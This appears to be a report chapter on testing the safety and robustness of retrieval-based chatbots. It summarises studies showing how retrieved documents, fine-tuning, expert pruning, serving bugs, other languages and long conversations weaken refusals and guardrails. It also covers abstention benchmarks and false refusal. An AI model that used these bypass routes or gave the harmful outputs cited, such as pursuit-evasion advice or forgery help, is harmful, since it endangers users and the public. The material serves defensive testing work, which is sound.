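Retrieval can supply a wrong passage or miss the right one, as in the childcare example, but it can also change how a model handles harmful requests. An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used no jailbreaks. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them.

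Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. The researchers judged that 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer, and with safe documents Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time. Models sometimes turned harmless information into harmful advice, as when one used a document on how police track vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. Other replies drew on the model's own knowledge, which it had withheld when it received the question alone. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources looks too different from the examples used in safety training. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. The unsafe response rate of the most resistant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only from 0.3% without documents to 0.7% with safe ones.

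Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more tightly. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia, and tested five open models under four conditions:

- no documents;
- documents that included the answer;
- documents on the same topic without the answer;
- random harmless documents.

All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer and the fewest with random documents, so a longer input alone does not seem to weaken refusals. With documents on the same topic, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without retrieval, or less often. Phi-4-14B gave them slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5-7B was the clearest exception. The finding that safe documents can make a model unsafe therefore seems to hold only for some models.

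Documents that contain the answer to a harmful question are the larger problem, and they can look harmless. An internal guide to spotting forged payslips could belong in the agency's knowledge base and still help a forger. In the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 41.3% when a document contained the answer.

A model can appear safe because it uses documents poorly. An and colleagues found that Gemma-7B seemed slightly safer with retrieval, then tested it on harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer. It refused 22.2% of them and answered only 42.5% correctly, while most of the other models refused very few and answered about two thirds correctly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that testers should separate a model's unwillingness to help from its inability to find the information, which is close to the difference between refusal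 and abstention. Otherwise, an agency that repairs a weak search component might not expect its safety score to fall.

An and colleagues found that models tended to answer more of the harmful questions as the number of documents rose. When the agency cut its passages from five to two, it may have made its chatbot much less reliable for other users while making it slightly less helpful to the forger.

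### Fine-tuning

An operator who fine-tunes a model trains it further on chosen examples, such as past helpdesk replies. This changes the model itself, so it can affect replies on subjects the examples never covered. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early warning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that even harmless training data can make a model less safe. Goh and colleagues note that commonly used datasets also had this effect. One plausible reason is that such data contains many examples of complying and none of refusing.

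Checking the examples for harmful content may not prevent this. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes training data that was deliberately built to weaken refusals and did so, even though a safety classifier found nothing harmful in it. This proves that such data can exist, but it doesn't show how often ordinary helpdesk replies would have the same effect.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) provides a more ordinary example. It fine-tuned a model to decline harmful requests in a psychologically informed way, and the model did well on requests like those in its training data. XSTest is a public test that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them. On 200 of its unsafe prompts, the original model refused 59%, but the fine-tuned model refused only 17%. An operator who tested only the kinds of request in the training data would have missed this drop. On another benchmark, putting the psychological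 guidance in the system prompt made the original model comply with fewer harmful requests, without further training.

### Guardrails

Many guardrails are language models, and extra text can change their verdicts. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five guardrail models 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five retrieved Wikipedia documents attached. Each query was as harmful as before, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The share of verdicts that changed, called the flip rate, averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%.

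They also tested the guardrails as output filters, on about 54,000 replies from eight models. They kept each reply fixed and varied whether the guardrail saw the documents along with the query. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts flipped.

Most flips made the verdict worse, though a flip can also correct an earlier mistake. In an average of 72% of the input flips, the guardrail had correctly flagged a harmful query and now passed it as safe. The researchers checked 150 of the output flips by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse. A single document produced most of the effect. Having the guardrail reason for longer, or warning it about the added context, helped only a little.

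Running an input filter before retrieval could avoid the problem. In the childcare chatbot, the filter checks the resident's message before the search component adds anything, so the policy pages can't influence it. A builder who moved the filter after retrieval, perhaps to screen documents for planted instructions, would expose it to the effect that She and colleagues measured. Testing the filter by itself on questions without retrieved text would not reveal the fault, because the filter still works on those questions.

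### Model version

An operator may have to change the model when a provider retires an old version, or may want to when a cheaper one appears. The new model may respond differently to the same system prompt and documents. Some experiments designed for other purposes give an idea of how much can change. In tests by An and colleagues, what might look like a minor update to Mistral's 7B model, from version 0.2 to 0.3, more than doubled the rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions without retrieval, from 8.7% to 20.5%.

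Newer guardrails are not always more stable, either. She et al. compared three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. The newest, Llama Guard 4, was the most stable of the three as an output filter, but as an input filter it had the highest flip rate of all five guardrails tested, at 24%. An operator who uses the same guardrail in both positions would need to test the upgrade in each.

Rewriting the system prompt may not make up for a worse model. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the choice of model explained far more of the variation in d′ than the prompt's priority did. The effect sizes were 0.91 for the model and 0.08 for priority, where 1 would mean that a factor explained all the variation not explained by the other factors.

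Instructions written for one model can also harm another. Anthropic added the length limit to Claude Code because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordier than Opus 4.6. Both models received the instruction, and the evaluation that exposed the problem showed a 3% drop for each. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model.

### Serving infrastructure

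Serving software runs the model, distributes requests among machines and picks each next word from the model's probabilities. A bug in this software can make replies worse even when the model, prompt and documents haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three such bugs that overlapped during August and early September.

The first bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

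The third bug sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. Anthropic had patched a related problem in December 2024, and the patch also hid a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. In August, engineers removed the patch because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the deeper fault began to affect users.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A correct final answer can therefore hide a serving fault as well as a retrieval fault. The company said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Tests on a separate, correctly configured server could not have detected that live requests were going to the wrong server.

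Settings that save computing time can weaken refusals. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many small networks, called experts. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts, and in some serving software this takes one line of configuration. The researchers cut nine models to about two thirds of the experts they would normally use and compared each with its unmodified version on 472 harmful requests.

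With eight requests running at once, the six models timed generated text 15 to 28% faster. But under a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE answered 65.0% of requests harmfully, up from 46.6%. The rates for two other models also rose significantly, by 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points. All three models lost less than two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so an operator who checked only accuracy would probably have approved the setting. The effect varied across the nine models, and two became safer.

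Most of the damage arose while the model was processing the prompt and generating its first few words. The researchers therefore used all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens (words or parts of words), and fewer after that. This largely restored refusals and kept at least 85% of the speed gain with 8 or 32 requests running at once. The experiment combines a hostile user with a setup change made without harmful intent. Because the user did not cause the weakness and need not know about it, classifying the resulting harm is a separate problem from finding it.

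### Testing the parts together

Because changes like these can weaken safety, Goh and colleagues test the safety of the whole application. They treat it as a black box, sending prompts through a single entry point and judging only the replies. The two government chatbots they tested gave notably different responses because their configuration and context differed, so a result for one could not be applied to the other. They think HarmBench, a safety benchmark, probably leaves filters out of its tests because so many configurations are possible. An agency's task is easier because it only has to test the configuration it runs.

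Testing the whole application can reveal faults that no part has by itself, but only if the tests reproduce the right conditions. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn too, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic traced the bug to the interaction between several systems. The bug had passed code reviews, tests of individual parts and tests of the complete product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a tester would have had to leave a conversation for more than an hour and then continue it to catch the bug. Applications that act through tools have more parts that can interact in this way.

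Black-box tests and component tests work best in sequence. Rerunning the same harmless questions and harmful requests after each change shows whether behaviour has shifted, and ablations can then locate the cause, as they did for Grok. Small shifts can occur even when nothing has changed. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the prompts in a different order and found net differences of up to 2.75 percentage points. If the agency's safety score falls by two points after someone edits the system prompt, the agency should repeat the test before blaming the edit.

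## How are unexpected inputs tested, and what do the tests find?

If a resident misspells "subsidy", the childcare chatbot should give her the same answer as if she had spelt it correctly. If she asks about a grant that isn't in the agency's documents, it should say that it doesn't know. Testers therefore check that the answer stays the same when they change the form of a request, and that the application declines to answer when it lacks the information. Strong models' performance now drops little, on average, when someone rewords a complete request. It drops much more when the user supplies the details over several messages, and the models still answer many questions after a tester has removed the answer from their documents.

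### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Writing out the correct answer to every variant of every question would take a long time. Software testers avoid this with metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a known way and check whether the two outputs relate to each other as they should. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, apply the method to language models. Let x be an input, f a change to it, and P(x) the model's output. For a change that should make no difference, the test requires

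P(f(x)) = P(x)

A model that sorts chat messages into positive, negative and neutral should give the same label to "I'm so tired", "I'm so exhausted" and the mistyped "I'm so tried". Researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, using nine types of test, and found various linguistic errors. They measured the pass rate, the share of tests in which the output was as expected. They call the altered inputs "adversarial", although an ordinary user might type most of them.

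Passing such a test shows only that the output was consistent. A chatbot that gives residents the same wrong employment rule however they spell their questions would pass, so testers also need some questions with known answers.

The variants themselves can be faulty. For negation, Racharak and colleagues expect the answer to reverse, but in their example, "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "would it be not uncommon". The two negatives cancel out, so the answer should still be no. A tester who applied the formula literally would mark that correct answer as a failure.

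Some types of variation are easier for a tester to check than others. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) separates sensitivity to rephrasing from the handling of noisy input, such as typing errors and voice transcription mistakes. It puts unfamiliar styles and mixed languages in a third category, performance on data unlike the training data. A simple program can swap two letters or replace bullet points with commas with little risk of changing the meaning. Dialect needs more care, because only a Singlish speaker can confirm that a Singlish version of the subsidy question still has the same meaning.

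### Details that arrive one message at a time

Many people start with a vague request and add details after seeing the reply. A resident might ask whether she can get the subsidy, then mention that she has just changed jobs, and only later say that her son is seven. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models handle such conversations.

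One study took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One instruction says that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and asks how long he needs to reach 60. The split version opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and gives the numbers in later, separate messages. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt for every 20 he makes, but a model that answers before it receives the message about melting will give three.

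GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. The experiment ran each combination of model, instruction and format ten times, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and might lose information. To check, the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once, as a bulleted list. Scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, so the pieces had kept nearly all of the meaning. When the models received the same pieces one at a time, scores averaged 39% lower than with the original instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, wrote 93.0% of database queries correctly from the original instruction, 86.5% from the list and 46.0% when given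 one piece at a time.

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and then relied on their earlier attempts. Results also became erratic, and the best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

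Repeating the details helps somewhat. When the simulated user restated everything in a final message, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it reached with complete instructions. Developers would have difficulty doing this in an application because they can't know which message will be the last. Restating all the earlier details in every message raised the average only to 65.3%.

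### Are simulated users and split questions realistic?

Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found mistakes by the simulated user or the automated graders in fewer than 5% of them. Mistakes that put the tested model at a disadvantage occurred in fewer than 2%. But the simulated user is unusually cooperative, since it stays on topic and eventually reveals everything the model needs, so they think the losses in real conversations are probably larger. They also cite a study of public chat logs showing that real users send incomplete requests, with slightly and severely incomplete ones equally common.

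In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and what to do. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, while a control group used any source they liked. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

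Incomplete descriptions explain only part of this gap, because participants also passed over correct suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict the human participants' failures, which is the more troubling result for testers. A government agency that tests its chatbot only with simulated residents could likewise miss failures that real residents would encounter.

Splitting questions automatically can introduce errors too. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studies retrieval applications, using questions that require several linked facts. It reports that the model splitting the questions could invent names or put two clues in one message, so the researchers reviewed every set of pieces by hand before spending much on experiments.

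*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a less obvious fault in its benchmark, which labels each point in a conversation as answerable or not, depending on whether the user has yet supplied every necessary detail. Eight people audited the 504 generated conversations and found that some "necessary" details only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. The label would have counted a correct answer as premature if the model gave it before the user supplied such a detail. After repairs with a judge model from a different family, and some deletions, 423 conversations remained.

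### Which older findings still hold?

Strong language models are now less sensitive to wording than testers often say. Early models such as BERT and GPT-2 could misread a sentence after a few characters were changed. In the bulleted-list control, GPT-4.1 kept 97.9% of its original score and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 100.1%, while three of the weakest models kept only 86 to 92%. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

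Some large changes don't show up in the averages, however. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 100.4% of its score overall, but its accuracy on database queries fell from 93.9% to 81.5%, a loss offset by a gain in describing tables. An operator whose application writes database queries would have been wrong to rely on the overall figure.

Models' difficulty with information spread over several messages has been more persistent. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

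*ToolTurns* (November 2026), a more recent benchmark of models that use software tools, also found that models scored 2 to 16 points lower on second follow-up requests than on opening requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score at both stages, falling from 74.7% to 68.6%. Some of the measured decline may come from the test itself. The automated judge did not see evidence from earlier in the dialogue, so it could have marked down a model for correctly reusing information from an earlier lookup. GPT-OSS lost points partly because it replied in plain text in 56.1% of its dialogues instead of using the required command to finish a task.

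Training can apparently remove much of the weakness, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to an instruction split across several messages as they would to the complete instruction. Afterwards, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues note that even the leading models still performed worse when instructions were split, so an operator should test for this in any application that holds conversations.

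### A field test at Singapore Airlines

The search assistant on Singapore Airlines' public website answers travel questions using the company's own documents. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an independent test of it, arranged with IMDA. The risk assessment covered toxic output, bias, privacy violations and adversarial input, but the testers concentrated on inaccurate and incomplete answers because wrong travel advice could be costly.

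The test used 2,800 questions, about two thirds of them fully synthetic. The rest were altered versions of questions from the airline's internal tests, with synonyms and misspellings chosen to resemble real use. Resaro left out adversarial variants, reasoning that the application's guardrails already dealt with them. In practice, the questions therefore tested narrow robustness, but they did not test the guardrails Resaro was relying on.

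To grade a reply, one model broke both the reply and the reference answer into separate claims, and a judge model compared them. Precision is the share of claims in the reply that the reference supports, and recall is the share of reference claims that appear in the reply. A combined score, F1, is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer says that travellers need a visa and that their passport must be valid for six months. A reply that mentions only the visa has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.67. The reply is accurate, but it could still leave a traveller stranded at the airport. The method gives every claim equal weight, and Resaro suggests that future tests give more weight to critical claims.

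Resaro then looked for the source of the errors by measuring the search component separately and checking whether the replies kept to the retrieved documents. If misspellings cause the search to miss pages, for instance, the airline can improve the search without changing the model. The published account gives no scores for the assistant, so it is useful for its method. It also recommends asking each question several times in future tests, because a small difference between results for the original and misspelt versions could be due to chance.

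### Removing the answer from the documents

Testing abstention requires questions that the documents definitely do not answer. KnowOrNot, the library by Foo and colleagues, produces them by taking questions that the documents do answer and removing the answers from the documents.

The library splits the documents into sentences, and a language model extracts atomic facts, which are statements that make sense on their own. One fact from the childcare pages might be that parents must apply within 60 days of starting a job. The model then writes one question for each fact, with an answer that comes from that fact alone.

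Official documents are repetitive. The 60-day rule might appear on three pages, so removing one copy would achieve little. KnowOrNot therefore removes near-duplicates with two filters. One compares keywords, and the other compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. By default, a new question must be at least 0.3 away from every question already selected, on a scale where 0 means identical.

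The filters are meant to satisfy a condition. If Aᵢ is the answer to a question and Fᵢ is the fact it came from, then

P(Aᵢ | Fᵢ) ≈ 1, and P(Aᵢ | Fⱼ) ≈ 0 for every other fact Fⱼ

In words, the source fact should make the right answer almost certain, and any other fact should make it almost impossible to derive.

The test is called leave-one-out. For each question, the library removes that question and its answer from the collection and draws the model's context from what remains. The correct reply is now some form of "I don't know." A grading model classifies each reply as an abstention or an answer. It then compares each answer with the expected one and rates it fully correct, partly correct or mostly incorrect. Foo and colleagues define factuality as the share of answers rated fully or partly correct.

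The sample data on space flight includes a question about which Apollo mission was the longest, at 12 days, 13 hours and 51 minutes. With the answer removed, the search supplied five related items, including the name of the first mission to land people on the Moon and the length of the longest Space Shuttle flight, but none that answered the question. The model still answered Apollo 17, which is correct, instead of abstaining.

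The condition also doesn't rule out answers that follow from several remaining facts together, although Foo and colleagues conclude that if no single remaining fact gives the answer, the remaining collection can't either. Suppose the documents say that a first child receives $300 a month and that a second child receives $100 more. Together these facts imply that a second child receives $400, though neither does alone. If the tester removed a sentence stating the $400, a model that worked it out from the other two would be right to answer. The filters compare how similar questions are and would not reliably catch this.

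Leave-one-out questions also stay close to the subject of the documents. IMDA has a separate test for topics outside an application's domain, such as when a resident asks the childcare chatbot about income tax. UNICC's *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) similarly uses separate audits for refusal of out-of-scope questions, hallucination, and resistance to jailbreaks in an application based on World Bank documents.

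### PolicyBench

Foo and colleagues used KnowOrNot to build PolicyBench, a set of 331 questions on Singapore government policy, with 135 on immigration, 112 on the national pension system, 55 on driving rules and 29 on health insurance. They tested GPT-4o with three system prompts. The basic prompt asked it to cite a fact or say "no citation". The conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the context and otherwise say "I don't know". The opinion prompt presented the documents as somebody's views and asked what that person would say.

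The model also received one of four contexts: no documents, everything except the removed item, the five items most similar to the question, or the five items closest to hypothetical answers that a model had written (a method called HyDE). The last column of the table combines the published abstention and factuality rates to show how often a user would have received a mostly incorrect answer.

| System prompt | Context | Abstained | Factuality of the answers given | Mostly incorrect, of all questions |
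|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 24.0% | 75% |
| Basic | Everything else | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54% |
| Basic | Five most similar items | 40.2% | 29.8% | 42% |
| Basic | HyDE | 39.0% | 22.8% | 47% |
| Conservative | Everything else | 49.2% | 25.0% | 38% |
| Conservative | Five most similar items | 60.7% | 33.1% | 26% |
| Conservative | HyDE | 60.1% | 27.3% | 29% |
| Opinion | Everything else | 32.0% | 28.0% | 49% |
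| Opinion | Five most similar items | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46% |
| Opinion | HyDE | 39.3% | 24.9% | 46% |

Replacing the basic prompt with the conservative one raised abstention by 21 to 23 points, whichever documents the model received. The change is easy to make, but GPT-4o still answered about four in ten questions in the best case. It also abstained less when it received the whole remaining collection than when it received five items, possibly because a longer context contains more material that looks like an answer.

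Abstention varied by subject. With the conservative prompt and five similar items, GPT-4o abstained on 84% of the driving questions but only 51% of the pension questions. Foo and colleagues also found that factuality was highest for health insurance, at 50%, and suggest that a model which answers a specialised question probably knows the subject. However, GPT-4o answered only eight of the 29 health insurance questions in that configuration, so the 50% represents four acceptable answers, which are too few to support the explanation.

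Two members of the team labelled samples of replies to check the automated graders. GPT-4.1, the grader they chose, differed from the human labels on only 4 of 338 abstention decisions, while the cheaper GPT-4o-mini differed on 17 of 340. Factuality was harder to judge, and GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 86% of 206 answers. It rated 12 of the 49 answers that people had labelled acceptable as mostly incorrect, and passed 16 of the 157 they had labelled bad. The abstention rates are therefore more trustworthy than the factuality rates. Because the team also used human labels to refine the grading instructions, agreement on new replies might be somewhat lower.

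The questions are tidier than those residents send and tend to use official vocabulary. The 247 immigration and pension questions came directly from official lists of frequently asked questions, and a model wrote the other 84 from official documents. Foo and colleagues suggest adding more realistic queries in future. The Open Data Institute in London built a much larger collection, CitizenQuery-UK, with over 22,000 synthetic questions and answers based on the British government's website, and used it to compare 11 models on factuality, verbosity and how often they abstained. Neither CitizenQuery-UK nor PolicyBench can show what happens when a resident misspells a question that also has no answer.

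### The August 2026 scores

GovTech uses the 331 PolicyBench questions for the robustness score in its Responsible AI Bench. The test uses the conservative prompt and gives the model either the whole remaining collection or items found with HyDE. In the August 2026 run, the field average was 58%. The 42 listed models with a robustness score ranged from 24% to 70%, and 39 of them scored at least 50%.

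Small differences in this ranking mean little. GovTech's top third starts at 61% and its bottom third ends at 55%, a gap of six points. A simple percentage based on 331 questions would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

The 58% probably reflects both abstention and factual accuracy, not abstention alone. An earlier GovTech scoreboard listed both measures for each of the two retrieval methods, along with an average. The current version still grades abstention first and then the factuality of any answers, but it describes the components differently and gives no formula. If the score is still an average of those four numbers, a model that abstains 85% of the time and answers acceptably in 31% of the remaining cases would score the same as one with 58% on both measures. An agency would probably prefer the first model because it gives fewer wrong answers.

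On the same assumption, GPT-4o's PolicyBench results would average about 40%, so the typical model of August 2026 is considerably better than GPT-4o but still has plenty of room to improve.

### When a correct answer counts as a failure

The Apollo 17 reply was true, and most people asking the question would have been happy with it. KnowOrNot's abstention score counts it as a failure because the model answered from memory. Counting such answers as failures is the test's main weakness, and it affects many questions. Without any documents, GPT-4o answered all the driving questions, 51% of them acceptably. It could therefore answer those 51% without the source fact, which the test assumes is nearly impossible.

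The strict rule is easier to defend for a government chatbot than for a space quiz. Across the PolicyBench configurations, 67% to 77% of the answers GPT-4o gave without support were mostly incorrect, and a resident cannot tell which ones. Government rules also change after a model's training ends. The agency could not rely on a second model to catch the mistakes either. When Foo and colleagues asked a version of Gemini with web search to check the answers, it classified 59% of the mostly incorrect ones as factual.

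An application with a wider purpose may need a different rule. Making a travel assistant abstain when asked which country Paris is in, just because its documents don't say, would serve little purpose. Whether the model may answer from what it learned in training depends on what the operator has promised users, so a tester should ask the operator before scoring.

Reporting the outcomes separately shows the effect of that choice. With the conservative prompt and five similar items, GPT-4o abstained on 61% of questions, gave acceptable answers to 13% and gave mostly incorrect answers to 26%. An operator that insists on documentary support would count 61% as successes, one that also accepts correct answers from memory would count 74%, and both would count the remaining 26% as failures.

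Leave-one-out also can't detect an application that abstains too readily, because the answer is always missing. The Changi Airport pilot measured this error, which AI Verify Foundation calls false refusal, as the share of refused requests that were within the chatbot's mandate and covered by its documents. A tester using KnowOrNot can check for false refusal by asking every question twice, once with the source fact in the collection and once without it.

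## Where does testing for bypassed refusals begin?

Whether a failure belongs under robustness or safety depends on whether anybody intended it and whether the result was harmful or merely wrong. The two answers often go together. Nobody intended the imaginary bicycle grant, which was merely wrong, while the man with the forged payslips wanted something harmful and got it. But a chatbot can also harm a person who was only asking for help. If one team tests for ordinary mistakes and another tests attacks, neither may look for this unintended harm.

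### Intent and harm are separate questions

All four combinations can occur in the childcare chatbot.

| | Nobody intended the failure | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| The result is wrong | A resident asks about a bicycle grant that doesn't exist, and the chatbot quotes an amount. | A prankster coaxes the chatbot into promising him a $10,000 subsidy and posts the screenshot. |
| The result is harmful | A mother asks in Tamil how to settle her toddler on a long flight, and the chatbot suggests an unsafe dose of medicine. | A man gets instructions for forging payslips after the chatbot first refused. |

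A reply is "harmful" here if it breaks the operator's rules on content that could hurt people, such as encouragement of self-harm, help with crime or unqualified medical advice. Wrong answers can hurt people too, as when a resident lost her subsidy because of the invented employment rule. Which errors count as harmful therefore depends on the application. Goh and colleagues give the example of an aerospace parts manufacturer, which may not be concerned about hateful content but could face serious safety problems from incorrect technical output. Such an operator would move some factual errors into the bottom row.

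Simply dividing tests into robustness and adversarial safety can leave harm without an attacker untested. In GovTech's Responsible AI Bench, the robustness questions concern government policy and GovTech calls the refusal prompts adversarial, so neither set includes the case of the mother with the toddler. A test that checked accuracy after a change of setup would also leave out her case, even though such changes can weaken refusals.

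### Asking in another language

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early measurement of accidental bypass. Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, and the researchers tested them on ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 in two scenarios. In the "unintentional" scenario, they sent each translated prompt alone, to imitate someone who writes in their own language and gets past the safeguards by accident. In the "intentional" scenario, they added a jailbreak text from a public website.

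In English, both models gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of the plain prompts. In the other nine languages, the average was 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4, and ChatGPT reached 28.25% in Bengali. With the jailbreak added, ChatGPT's rate was 72.06% in English and 80.92% in the other languages. Using another language multiplied ChatGPT's rate by about 16 without the jailbreak but by only 1.1 with it, so a tester who ran only the jailbreak prompts would have concluded that language made little difference.

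"Unintentional" describes the choice of language better than the request, because all the prompts ask for something harmful, and 300 of them come from conversations in which people were trying to provoke a model. Some could still come from a person in trouble. For example, one asks about hiding self-harm, and ChatGPT handled it safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer unsafely in Thai and Swahili.

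Deng and colleagues also scored the same replies to the plain prompts on the assumption that the user was an attacker, counting a prompt as a failure if the reply in any of the languages was unsafe. ChatGPT's failure rate then rose to 44.76%. This rate is relevant for a determined attacker, who can try every language. A Bengali speaker can't make much use of the other eight languages, so the rate in Bengali is the relevant one for her.

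These models are old, and plain translation has since become much less effective. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent translated single requests from the same collection to seven later models. Only DeepSeek's gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any language.

The protection may still be weaker than the refusals suggest. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that received harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in English remained. This doesn't show how often users would receive harmful replies. However, the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds a consistent body of work, including a 2026 study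 of 12 Indic languages, in which vulnerabilities increase as languages become scarcer in training data.

Guardrails also have a problem with languages other than English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that one guard model is now reported to cover 119 languages, but that multilingual safety data relies heavily on machine translations from English. Translated sentences may not resemble what a worried parent types in Tamil, so the agency would need Tamil speakers to write some of its test messages.

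### Distress that emerges over a conversation

Safeguards can also fail in long conversations where nobody is trying to defeat them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

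*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports a controlled test showing how much can depend on how a person reveals distress. The researchers wrote a conversation of 21 everyday messages, in which the user wants help replying to a friend or cooking with pasta and an egg. They then added five cues suggesting depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. A typical cue was an apology for being slow after sleeping badly. One version put all five cues in the last message, and the other put one in every fifth message. The design resembles the split instructions that Laban and colleagues used to test accuracy.

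Three community mental health support workers helped write nine scenarios, covering three conditions at three levels of seriousness. Two of the workers independently chose the reply they would expect in each scenario, using a scale of five levels: no acknowledgement, empathy, a gentle suggestion of support, a firm instruction to seek support, and dealing with the person's safety before the task. A model met the standard if its reply to the last message was at least as strong as both workers expected.

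| Model | Met the standard, cues together | Met the standard, cues spread out | At least suggested support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |

GPT-5.5 scored 3% even though it at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations, because the support workers wanted something stronger in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 did worse. It failed to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of the conversations when the cues were spread out, compared with 1% when they came together. Other practitioners might set a different standard, but that probably wouldn't explain the decline within each model, since spreading the cues out changed only one worker's expectations, in one scenario.

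The ranking of the models is a little less secure because the automated grader was a Claude model and the two Claude models did best. However, the first author graded 80 replies by hand, and those grades closely matched the automated ones. Peart and colleagues also tested the models without a system prompt, memory or filters, so an agency would have to repeat the test on its own chatbot.

OpenAI's own results look much better, partly because they measure something different. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. It also estimates that OpenAI's latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In those long conversations, the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the model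 has a request to refuse. The user in the Peart experiment wants help with dinner, so a model could refuse every dangerous request and still miss that she needs help.

OpenAI describes the examples in its tests as "adversarially selected", meaning that it chose ones likely to produce a bad reply. The users they represent need not be adversaries. In the same document, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of conversations would include few of these, so it makes sense to choose hard cases, but the resulting error rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails in typical use.

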